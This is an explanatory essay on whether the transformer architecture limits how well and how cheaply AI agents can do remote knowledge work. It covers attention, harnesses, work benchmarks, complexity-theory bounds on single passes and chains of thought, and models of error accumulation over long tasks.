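# Does the transformer architecture limit how well and how cheaply AI can do remote knowledge work?

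## What is being asked, and what would count as a limit?

The transformer is a design for neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most current AI. Researchers at Google published it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude grew out of it, and so did AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. Most researchers think nearly all leading agents still use the transformer, although the companies that make the strongest ones publish little about their design.

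AI agents now do some remote knowledge work. Some researchers argue that the transformer architecture will keep agents from doing such work unaided as well and as cheaply as a person. Others attribute the remaining failures to training, tools and cost, and expect them to become less common. The two groups often misunderstand each other, partly because "cannot do the job" can mean several things, and telling those meanings apart takes some knowledge of how these systems work.

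### How a transformer produces text

Before 2017, most translation systems processed a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed a network without the running summary, "based solely on attention mechanisms", in which each position in a text can draw directly on other positions.

A language model of this kind first splits its input into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer the network computes three new vectors for every token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The output of attention at position *i* is a weighted average of the values at that position and all earlier ones:

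$$\text{out}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The weight *a* is large when a query and a key match well. In "the invoice was late because the supplier had lost it", the position of "it" can take most of its new content from "invoice". Each layer does this several times in parallel with different weights, then transforms every position separately and passes the result to the next layer.

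After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. Writing a long report takes the same steps as writing a one-word answer, repeated many thousands of times.

The designers fix the number of layers when they build the network, so a model has the same number of sequential steps for the token after "2 + 2 =" as for the token that states a company's tax bill. It can get more steps by first writing out its working, which is called a chain of thought. Suppose a network has 100 layers. One pass gives 100 sequential steps. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of working, each of which feeds into the next, the sequence can run to 100,000 steps.

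The weights, the numbers that determine the queries, keys and values, also stay fixed while the model is in use and change only when the developer trains it again. Developers set them first by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and then by rewarding good answers and actions. On any job, the model has only what training left in its weights and what is in its context window, which limits how many tokens it can take into account at once.

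### From a model to an agent

A model alone takes in text, puts out text, and stops. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes it in the glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) as having "no memory between calls, and no loop". The software around the model, called the harness, supplies memory and a loop. Some engineers call all or part of this software the scaffold.

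The harness starts the loop by putting instructions, a list of tools and the task in the context window. The model writes a request in a set format, for instance to open a bank statement. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or spending. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, also counts keeping track of state and resuming interrupted work among the harness's functions.

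Memory shows how much the surrounding software matters. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), an agent runs the finances of a simulated company and has to keep its cash balance positive. Its conversation history resets every month, and only a notepad carries over. The harness displays the five most recent notes automatically, and the agent can search for older ones. If the agent agrees to something in February and writes no note about it, it won't know about the agreement in March unless the company's records contain it. The model's weights are the same in both months, so anything that looks like experience on the job is text that the agent saved and later retrieved.

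A weakness of the model is therefore not necessarily a weakness of the agent, since a model that adds badly can call a calculator. For the same reason, a failed test does not by itself show which part failed. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says of its own testing that any evaluation of an agent evaluates the model and the harness together.

### How much work a person can do through a computer

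Remote knowledge work is paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer. An analyst at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimated how much of it there is using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. The analyst had the language model GPT-4o label each task as remote or not, and it labeled about 34% of them remote. The analyst then checked a small random sample by hand and found the labels sensible, which would catch gross errors but not a bias of a few percentage points.

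The remote tasks are spread thinly across occupations. The five most important tasks are all remote in only about 13% of occupations, and the top three are all remote in only 18%. An older, better-known study by the economists Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs, which account for 46% of wages, entirely from home. They used survey answers about whole occupations, such as whether people work outdoors or use email, to estimate which jobs could move home in a pandemic. Epoch AI suggests that the pandemic led people to relax their standards for what counts as doing a job remotely. For example, doctors saw patients by video, possibly with some loss of quality.

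The count by task seems the better guide to automation, as long as it isn't read as a share of hours or pay. On that count, an agent that did every remote task perfectly would take over part of a great many jobs but all of relatively few. Even so, in Epoch AI's most conservative scenario, full automation of remote work doubles the size of the US economy, though that result depends heavily on assumptions about how well remote work can substitute for in-person work.

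### Which human, and at what price

"Human-level" could mean as good as the median worker in an occupation, or as good as the professional a client would hire, which is usually a harder standard to meet. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses the second standard, comparing an agent's output with what an experienced freelancer delivered for the same brief.

Familiarity with the job matters too, including when interpreting the time horizon, a much-quoted measure of AI agents. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports time horizons in a running series, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its human times come mostly from professionals with about five years' experience who had never seen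 the project before, and METR likens them to new hires or freelance contractors. A bookkeeper who has kept one firm's accounts for six years will beat a newcomer of equal skill, so an agent could match the newcomer and still be a poor replacement for the bookkeeper.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three tests of paid or work-like tasks, which differ in how the work is judged. In the Remote Labor Index and in GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, human experts compare the agent's output with a professional's. In APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, a language model checks the output against a list of criteria. Using a list is quick and consistent, but a flaw that isn't covered by the list doesn't lower the agent's score. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed lists but abandoned them because they were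 often insufficient. A design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. Human comparison has a weakness too, because, as Brand and Burnham note, little is public about whether the judges think like a paying customer or react to surface polish.

In all three tests, the agent gets one complete brief and returns one set of results. Real clients leave things out and change their minds, and a human worker asks them questions. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not show that agents can take over whole professions. They expect workers to spend more time planning, delegating and checking. Whether the agent is then doing the job "unaided" depends on how much checking it still needs.

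The standard is higher still when a task must be done right every time. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts from that of succeeding in all of them. If errors are independent, an agent that gets a task right 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of getting it right three times in a row, and about a 3% chance of getting all twelve monthly accounts right in a year.

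The total cost of a job includes the charge for running the model, any failed attempts, and the time people spend writing the brief, checking the result and repairing it. If a run costs $5 and an accountant takes an hour to verify it, the job costs $5 plus the accountant's hour. The demanding form of the question is therefore whether an agent, working alone between brief and delivery, can consistently produce work that a client would accept as readily as a hired professional's, at no greater total cost.

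### Four claims under one heading

People who say that transformers cannot do this may mean any of four things.

The *single-pass claim* is that one run through the layers cannot do the task. This is certainly true of present models for some tasks. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) tested models that had to answer without a chain of thought. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people roughly three minutes. The older GPT-5, working as an agent with tools and a chain of thought, has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's software tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the ratio means little, but such a wide gap in favour of the older model shows that single-pass performance is a poor guide to what an agent can do.

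The single-pass figure is rising too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's newer model between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The same research project had earlier forecast about 30 minutes for the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because Astra is close to the limit of what the test can measure. Still, some of the apparent limit on single passes was specific to earlier models. Results in complexity theory are firmer evidence that single passes are limited, because they prove that a fixed amount of computation per token can never do certain things.

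The much stronger *agent claim* is that no transformer agent could do the task, whatever its chain of thought, tools, memory and number of attempts. A single agent that does the task reliably would refute it. Failed agents, however many, cannot establish it, because the next model or a better harness might succeed. Establishing it requires a proof, or at least a failure that persists while everything except the architecture improves.

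The *training claim* is that a transformer could do the task but current training does not teach it. Training by reward works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as code with tests. Much office work can't be checked this way. Fixed weights are harder to classify as a limit of training or of architecture. The attention formula does not rule out further training on the job, so an agent's failure to learn a client's habits may be due more to how developers deploy models than to the transformer itself.

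The *cost claim* is that an agent can do the task but costs more than a person. The architecture contributes to this cost because each token attends to all earlier ones. A text of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million comparisons every time attention runs, and a text ten times as long needs about 5 billion, a hundred times as many. But the cost also depends on chip prices, the size of the model, the supplier's margin and the number of wasted attempts, all of which can change while the architecture stays the same.

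A strict architectural limit is a bound on performance that no amount of training, data, computation or tooling can remove without changing the architecture. The single-pass and agent claims describe such limits. The training claim does not, and the cost claim does only if the architecture fixes the cost. Even a proven limit on single passes matters to an employer only on tasks where the agent cannot get around it by writing out intermediate steps or using a spreadsheet.

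### A month's bookkeeping

Consider a small law firm that closes its books at the end of December. One of the jobs in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, a test of AI agents on month-end accounts, has this setting. The agent gets 90 files and a short request to reconcile the ledger of costs that the firm has advanced for its clients with the general ledger. It also has to check that the firm recorded "hard" costs as money the clients owe and "soft" costs as expenses. (Hard costs are typically sums paid to outsiders, such as court fees, and soft costs are things like in-house copying.)

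The single-pass claim would apply if someone pasted in the ledgers and asked for the discrepancy immediately, with no working. The model would have to match the entries and add up the amounts within its fixed stack of layers, and it might well fail. That failure wouldn't matter to the law firm, because no bookkeeper works that way and an agent can write a formula instead.

The agent claim holds only if every agent would fail at closes of this kind, even with all the files and tools, any number of retries, and training on similar closes. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that for 58% of the 160 tasks in the launch version, no model produced a full solution in any of eight runs. This doesn't establish the claim, because missing training or faulty tasks could also produce that result. Anthropic's guide warns that when strong models never pass a task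 over many trials, the task itself is usually broken. That is less likely here because Mercor's accountants solved every task themselves. But the grading is also strict. A full solution must meet every criterion, about 14 per task on average, so near misses count as failures.

Under the training claim, the agent would find the right documents but treat them wrongly. Mercor reports many failures like this. Roughly seven in ten failures of the three best models were failures of reasoning, as when a model spotted a discrepancy early on and then left it out of the final journal entry. A harness built specially for accounting raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points, so better tools do not look like the main remedy. Training on graded closes might be, which could be checked by training a model on some firms and testing it on others. (Mercor sells expert-made datasets, so it has a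 commercial interest in that diagnosis.) Models already have some ability to do a month's close. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, an earlier test on a real software company's books, in which the strongest models typically came within 1% of the human accountants' balances after the first month.

If the transformer architecture made this work too expensive, AI could produce a correct set of books, but only at too high a price. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of Mercor's criteria on a budget of $1 per task and 56.4% on a budget of $50, so the smaller budget accounts for much of its failure at $1. At the $50 limit it spent about $32 per run, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 spent about $5 and scored less than 4 points lower. If both are transformers, a sixfold difference in price for nearly the same score is hard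 to attribute to the architecture. Neither amount is the full price of closing the books, however. The most consistent model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, got only 2.6% of tasks fully right on all eight runs, so the firm would still have to pay an accountant to find out which months were wrong.

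## Does the fixed amount of computation per token rule out some tasks?

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue briefly in *Hallucination Stations* that some tasks are beyond any language model and any agent built on one. If the argument were sound, it would establish the claim about agents for those tasks.

### Counting operations

Attention compares the *N* tokens of a prompt in pairs, using vectors of *d* numbers, so Sikka and Sikka put the work at roughly *N*²·*d* operations. That amount depends on the prompt's length, not the question's difficulty. When they ran Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on 17-token prompts, it performed 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra puzzle.

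Some tasks need more operations than a model performs. Listing every string of *k* symbols from an alphabet of *n* takes *n*ᵏ steps, and multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices by the schoolbook method takes about *n*³. A model that performs fewer steps than a task needs can get the right answer only by luck. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of complexity *n*³ or more, with *n* smaller than *N*, and they conclude the same about agents. As proof, they cite the 1965 time-hierarchy theorem, by which a computer with enough extra time can solve some problems it couldn't solve before.

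*N*²·*d* limits the computation in one run of the network, but a model runs again for every token it writes. For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten symbols from a two-symbol alphabet, so a model that lists them all one symbol at a time runs more than 10,000 times. Its total computation grows with the length of the answer, so the limit on a single run constrains the model only when it has to answer immediately.

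Even for a single run, the operation count does not rule out the matrix example. Two 100×100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so a prompt that spells them out has an *N* of at least 20,000 and an *N*² of at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method needs one million multiplications. A model may well get the product wrong, but not because it has too few operations. The time-hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems need more time, but it doesn't show that any particular business task is one of them.

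Sikka and Sikka also claim that one agent can't check another's work on hard tasks, since checking the work is often harder than doing it. Their example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. To confirm by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, a checker has to compare it with about 10¹⁷ others. But they don't allow the checker to use bounds or shortcuts, both of which real planning software relies on. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) also argue for limits in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, but they concede that people have efficiently solved very large cases of some problems that are intractable in theory.

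Many results also take much more computation to find than to check. Suppose a client of the law firm pays $18,412.60 without saying which of 40 open invoices the payment covers. There are about a trillion possible combinations of invoices, but a second agent or a calculator can check a proposed combination by adding up its invoices. Verification becomes as hard as Sikka and Sikka describe when someone wants a guarantee that no better answer exists, which most clients don't ask for.

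### Many operations, few of them in sequence

A better argument for a limit is that some problems seem to need a long chain of operations, each depending on the result of the one before, and a single pass through a large model allows only a short chain. The pass involves billions of operations, but most of them run in parallel.

Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The *depth* of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. The number of gates may grow at most as a fixed power of the input length, and the circuits may also use gates that count, such as gates that test whether at least half of their inputs are on. Roughly, these are the problems that enough processors working in parallel could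 solve in the same amount of time however long the input is.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof allows the precision of the model's internal numbers to grow as fast as the logarithm of the input length, though real models use a fixed precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) accounts for fixed precision and rounding and proves a tighter bound, AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the counting gates. No AC⁰ circuit can tell whether an arbitrarily long string of zeros and ones has an odd or an even number of ones.

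Some problems are only conjectured to lie outside TC⁰. The class P contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input length. Nobody has proved that P is larger than TC⁰, but nearly all theorists believe it is. If they are right, no single pass can reliably solve systems of linear equations of every size or decide whether a set of if-then rules is consistent.

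Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism, which also makes transformers practical to train on enormous amounts of text. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have similar limits. They say their theorem applies only to exact solutions on inputs that are "large enough", and that it doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, which agents do constantly.

### A limit on combining facts

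Peng and colleagues found a different limit, on how much information one layer can pass along. For example, a prompt might list the mother of every person in a town, then each mother's profession, and end with the question "What is the profession of John's mother?" Answering it requires composing two functions, *mother of* and *profession of*.

In a single layer, the position that has to produce the answer receives a weighted average of everything before it. Each attention head (one of the parallel copies of attention in a layer) condenses the whole list of professions into *d* numbers plus one total weight. The layer has to fix its weights before anything has established that John's mother is Helen. To be sure of the right answer, it would have to take in the entire list. For *n* people the list holds *n* log₂ *n* bits, so with *H* heads and *p* bits per number a single layer must sometimes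 fail whenever

$$n\log_2 n > H(d+1)p.$$

With 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the right-hand side is 198,144 bits, so the bound starts to apply when the list has about 14,000 people. If the list holds twice as many bits as the layer can pass, then on average over random lists, the layer gets at least one question in six wrong.

Two layers are enough to get around this limit in principle, since the first can find Helen and the second can look up her profession, and real models have dozens. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not apply beyond one layer. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends this kind of argument to models with more layers by treating each layer as a round of messages between players who each hold part of the prompt.

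Peng and colleagues base their argument for any fixed number of layers on memory. A computer can simulate a transformer's pass over *N* tokens using working memory that grows only as the logarithm of *N*, which is enough to hold a few pointers into the text. Problems that can be solved with so little memory form the class L. Most theorists believe that L excludes *derivability*, the problem of deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from given premises to a given conclusion. If they are right, a single pass can't solve derivability for every prompt. Peng and colleagues call results of this kind "mere warnings" because they apply only above some unknown size.

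### Five cups

The standard example of a problem that needs sequential steps is a version of the shell game. Five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. The task is to work out where each cup ends up.

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| positions 1 and 2 | B C E D A |
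| positions 2 and 5 | B A E D C |

Four swaps are easy, but a model that has to answer in one pass can't go through a thousand in order, because it has fewer layers than swaps. It can instead work in parallel, merging neighbouring swaps into combined rearrangements, then merging those in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds of merging, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers is fixed.

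Theorists know of a way around this for up to four cups, but not for five. With five cups, the problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most theorists believe, no transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily long swap sequences in one pass.

However, a fixed number of layers can be enough for long inputs. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated the input lengths that a fixed number of layers can handle for regular languages, a family of problems that includes cup-tracking. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve any of these problems by reading the input once from left to right. For five cups, it needs 120 states, one for each possible order. With 32 layers, suitable weights exist for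 inputs up to length 107. With 80 layers, as in the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, they exist for inputs up to about 440,000, enough in principle to track about 440,000 swaps. Every four extra layers double the maximum length.

Writing the intermediate rows down removes the need for depth. To produce each new row, the model needs only the previous row and the next swap, which is the same small job every time. A thousand swaps then take a thousand short lines, and the answer is right as long as every line is. (Whether small errors build up over so many lines is a separate question, about reliability.)

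Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on made-up sequences of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing among five options, even when the researchers supplied the intermediate results as extra training targets. Only the models that wrote out the intermediate results solved the task well. An agent can also write and run a short program that performs the rearrangements.

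### How much power do written steps add?

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, related the number of written steps to what a transformer can compute. Let *t*(*n*) be the number of tokens of working that the model may write for an input of length *n*, and let CoT(*t*(*n*)) be the set of problems it can then solve. Up to logarithmic factors in the upper bound,

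$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq \mathsf{TIME}(t(n)^2+n^2).$$

TIME here counts the steps of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. The left side means that some transformer can do anything such a machine can do in *t* steps, using *t* tokens of working. The right side means that a transformer with *t* tokens of working can do no more than a computer could do in roughly *t*² time. The left-hand result assumes slightly idealised attention and scaling between layers.

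| Tokens of working for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems in L |
| About *n* | All regular languages, including five cups with any number of swaps |
| About *n*² | Also whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

Li and colleagues reached a similar result with circuits. If a circuit of *T* gates solves a problem, a transformer can solve it with *T* written steps, one per gate. At each step, attention fetches the gate's two inputs, the rest of the network computes the gate's output, and the model writes it down for later gates to use.

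Sikka and Sikka anticipated the objection that reasoning models escape their bound by writing long chains of thought. They gave two reasons for doubting it and said they would analyse the question more rigorously in later work. One reason is that each run of the network still has the same limited complexity. But the theorems above show that the limit on each run doesn't carry over to a sequence of runs. Cubic-time tasks are in P, so a transformer can do them if it writes enough steps.

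Sikka and Sikka's other reason, that the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks, is stronger. A computation with 100³ steps could need a million tokens of working, as much as the largest context windows they mention. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves expect that running a large transformer that many times would often be impractical. Sikka and Sikka also cite work by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked discs between pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Writing them all out would exhaust most models' context windows, but a program that prints them takes about ten lines. Tools therefore matter more than longer chains of thought for tasks like this, and Sikka and Sikka accept that systems combining several components can achieve more than a single model.

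### One fixed model, and an agent around it

The theorems about chain of thought let the context window, or the precision of the model's numbers, grow with the input. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that this describes a family of ever larger models, whereas a company deploys one model with one window. They show that what the system can compute depends largely on how the harness selects the model's next input once the text outgrows the window. If the harness keeps replacing old text with a short summary, the system has only a constant amount of working memory, however long it runs. If it slides the window along the stored text and appends each new token to the end, the memory can grow in proportion to the input.

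If the harness can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. Cui and colleagues point out that this is true whatever the transformer is like. The result is therefore little evidence of the transformer's own abilities, but it does mean that nobody can prove agents with such tools are computationally too weak for office work.

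*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made both halves of the comparison more precise. It first proved that no fixed transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. In the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1, for example, each extra term changes the right answer. But in a long enough sum, the numbers that encode token positions begin to repeat and very small attention weights round to zero, so the model eventually can't distinguish one long sum from another.

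Unlimited precision helps less than one might expect. Qiao and colleagues show that in a transformer with *L* layers, changing one earlier token in an input of length *n* moves the final output by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where *C* depends on the model. As the input grows, the effect shrinks towards zero, so the model can't keep a fixed margin of confidence on tasks where a single digit changes the answer. They also prove that, if there are few acceptable ways to write out the working, training with some randomness has zero probability of producing a transformer that is right at every length. Whether an infinitely precise transformer could be Turing-complete without such conditions remains open.

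These results don't establish the text length at which problems begin. *C* can be enormous because attention weights grow exponentially with the scores. A token whose score is 20 points above the others gets about 485 million times the weight of any one of them. A model with sharp enough attention could therefore pick out a single token in a far longer text than any current context window holds.

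Qiao and colleagues then describe an agent that avoids the limit. Its memory starts with the input. A decision module, which is a transformer, reads the memory and determines whether to stop. If not, a simple tool passes material to an execution module, also a transformer, which does one small piece of the computation. Another tool writes the result back to memory, and the loop starts again. For any Turing machine, Qiao and colleagues construct an agent of this kind that reproduces one machine step per loop. Finite precision is enough because each call produces only a short output and the growing memory is stored outside the transformers. The same transformer can serve as both modules if it gets a different prompt for each.

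They also compared the two set-ups on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. A model either wrote out its reasoning in a single response or ran in the loop, where it repeatedly chose an operation, calculated it and saw the shortened expression. The tools in the loop did no arithmetic. At 30 operators, the loop raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points for three fairly small models. Over the whole test, one of them, GLM4.5-air, made 126 mathematical errors in the loop and 341 without it. However, it also failed 79 more times in the loop by running out of space or breaking the required format. On short expressions, the loop sometimes did no better or did worse.

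The experiment is good evidence that breaking work into steps helps, but weak evidence for the theorem. An expression with 30 operators is far too short for position codes to repeat, and the models' architecture almost certainly allows the task they failed.

### A solution can exist without training finding it

Most of the positive theorems are existence proofs, in which the theorist chooses the weights by hand and shows that the resulting network solves the problem. Training instead adjusts the weights to fit examples, which many different sets of weights can do. A model trained on games of up to 20 swaps might learn to track the cups, or it might learn shortcuts that work up to 20 swaps but fail at 50.

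Theory can partly predict which solutions are hard to learn. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies when a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. One hard task is checking whether the two halves of a text are identical. In the idealised transformers that the paper analyses, the amount of information that can pass from the first half to the second is small and grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. For functions like this, the network's size or precision has to increase with the input, and in experiments models had trouble extending them to longer inputs. A similar office task is confirming that two long contracts match word for word, for which any agent should use a file-comparison program.

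Training data also matters. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that transformers learn a general method for deciding whether a path joins two points in a network only if they are trained on the right data. So a proof that a transformer *can* do a job doesn't assure an employer that the model on sale does it. The 2025 experiments by Merrill and Sabharwal on regular languages are more encouraging, because the depth at which training succeeded closely matched the depth that their theory requires.

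### Do these bounds matter for paid work?

The impossibility theorems show that no fixed network can handle inputs of every length. An employer's inputs are finite, so a fixed network could still handle every length the employer will ever supply. However, Peng and colleagues note that difficulties often begin at modest sizes, and they give examples of language models failing to combine a few facts. Those models date from early 2024 or before, so their failures don't show where the limits of current agents lie.

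The theorems also concern exact answers in the worst case. A delivery company would benefit from a route 5% shorter than its present one and doesn't need proof that it is the shortest possible. Bookkeeping requires exact answers, but the computations are usually light. To reconcile two ledgers of 10,000 entries each, a program can sort each one with roughly 130,000 comparisons and then compare them in order. Tracking the ownership of shares through hundreds of transfers is much like the five cups problem, and a company secretary keeps a register for the same reason that a model should write out its steps.

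People face many of the same limits. If a problem needs more steps than any computer could perform, a person couldn't perform them either. An analyst who tested one route per second would need about two billion years to try every route through 20 cities. Few people could follow a thousand swaps in their heads. Unlike a model limited to a single pass, a person can think longer about a harder question before answering, but an agent with a chain of thought can do that too. The fair comparison is therefore between a person with paper and a spreadsheet and an agent with a scratchpad and a programming language, and none of the theorems shows that the agent must do worse.

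The single-pass limit can still cause errors in an agent's work when the model answers immediately instead of working through the steps. Suppose an agent is reviewing a lease in which one amendment replaces a clause, a later one restores part of it, and a side letter changes the rent again. If the model states the current rent without first listing the changes in order, it relies on a single pass to keep track of them. The remedy is to train the model to recognise such cases, or to have the harness require a written list of changes.

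## Do small errors add up until long tasks fail?

A transformer can get around the limits of a single pass by writing out intermediate steps, but it can make a mistake at each step. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that such mistakes doom language models that write one token at a time. This argument is part of his wider case against language models, and he bases it on one formula.

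### LeCun's formula

If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the probability that all *n* tokens are right is (1−*e*)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that nobody fixes mistakes. If an agent catches and fixes 90% of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% effectively becomes 0.1%, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from about 1 in 23,000 to 37%. But if the agent still fixes only 90% at 10,000 steps, the chance is close to zero again, so it has to fix a larger share of its mistakes as tasks get longer.

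*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to reach an optimistic conclusion, that small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks feasible. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of finishing without an error falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The gain of 0.9 percentage points would look like almost no progress on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

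Tokens are also a poor unit for counting errors, because one wrong digit in an account number can spoil a report, while writing "big" instead of "large" doesn't. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats an output as acceptable if it is close enough to a reference answer. For code, closeness can be measured by the number of failed tests. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that errors are independent of one another, since a transformer attends to its own earlier output. It also cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a text.

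The formula isn't specific to transformers. A clerk who mistypes 1% of entries and never checks them also has a 37% chance of getting 100 entries right. The formula would establish an architectural limit only if the architecture kept *e* above some minimum or made repair impossible. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests a source of such a minimum. It attributes errors to slightly imprecise attention when the context contains many similar tokens, and its own formula fits the error rates on several tasks, including some where the prompt explains the method. But the derivation isn't rigorous, and the paper also gives an example of how to reduce the errors.

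### A half-life for agents

An agent's work doesn't divide neatly into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by the time that skilled people need, and suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. If *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

$$S(t)=2^{-t/T}.$$

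An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's explanation is that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all go right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The half-life model can be tested against METR's data. Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.8 gives *t* = *T* log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 *T*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this close enough, given the noise. For the later Claude Opus 4.5, the horizons on METR's original set of tasks were 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of only 0.09. From the same 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

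Compared with a constant failure rate, then, Opus 4.5 was worse on short tasks and better on very long ones. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton, another analyst, had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, which one can write as

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T)^k}.$$

With *k* = 1, this is the half-life model, and with *k* below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

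| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 0.32 *T* | 0.15 *T* |
| 99% horizon | *T*/69 | *T*/1,160 |
| Chance of success on a task of length 4*T* | 6% | 20% |

The value of *k* matters a great deal to an employer who needs 99% reliability. With Opus 4.5's *T* of 4 hours 49 minutes, the 99% horizon is about four minutes if *k* is 1 and 15 seconds if *k* is 0.6. But a *k* of 0.6 doesn't fully fit the measured horizons, since it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and the measured one is 27. Ord was puzzled by this and suspected that there was too little data on any one model. METR's own curve fits about as well as Hamilton's but puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher, so nobody can estimate that horizon from these data with any confidence.

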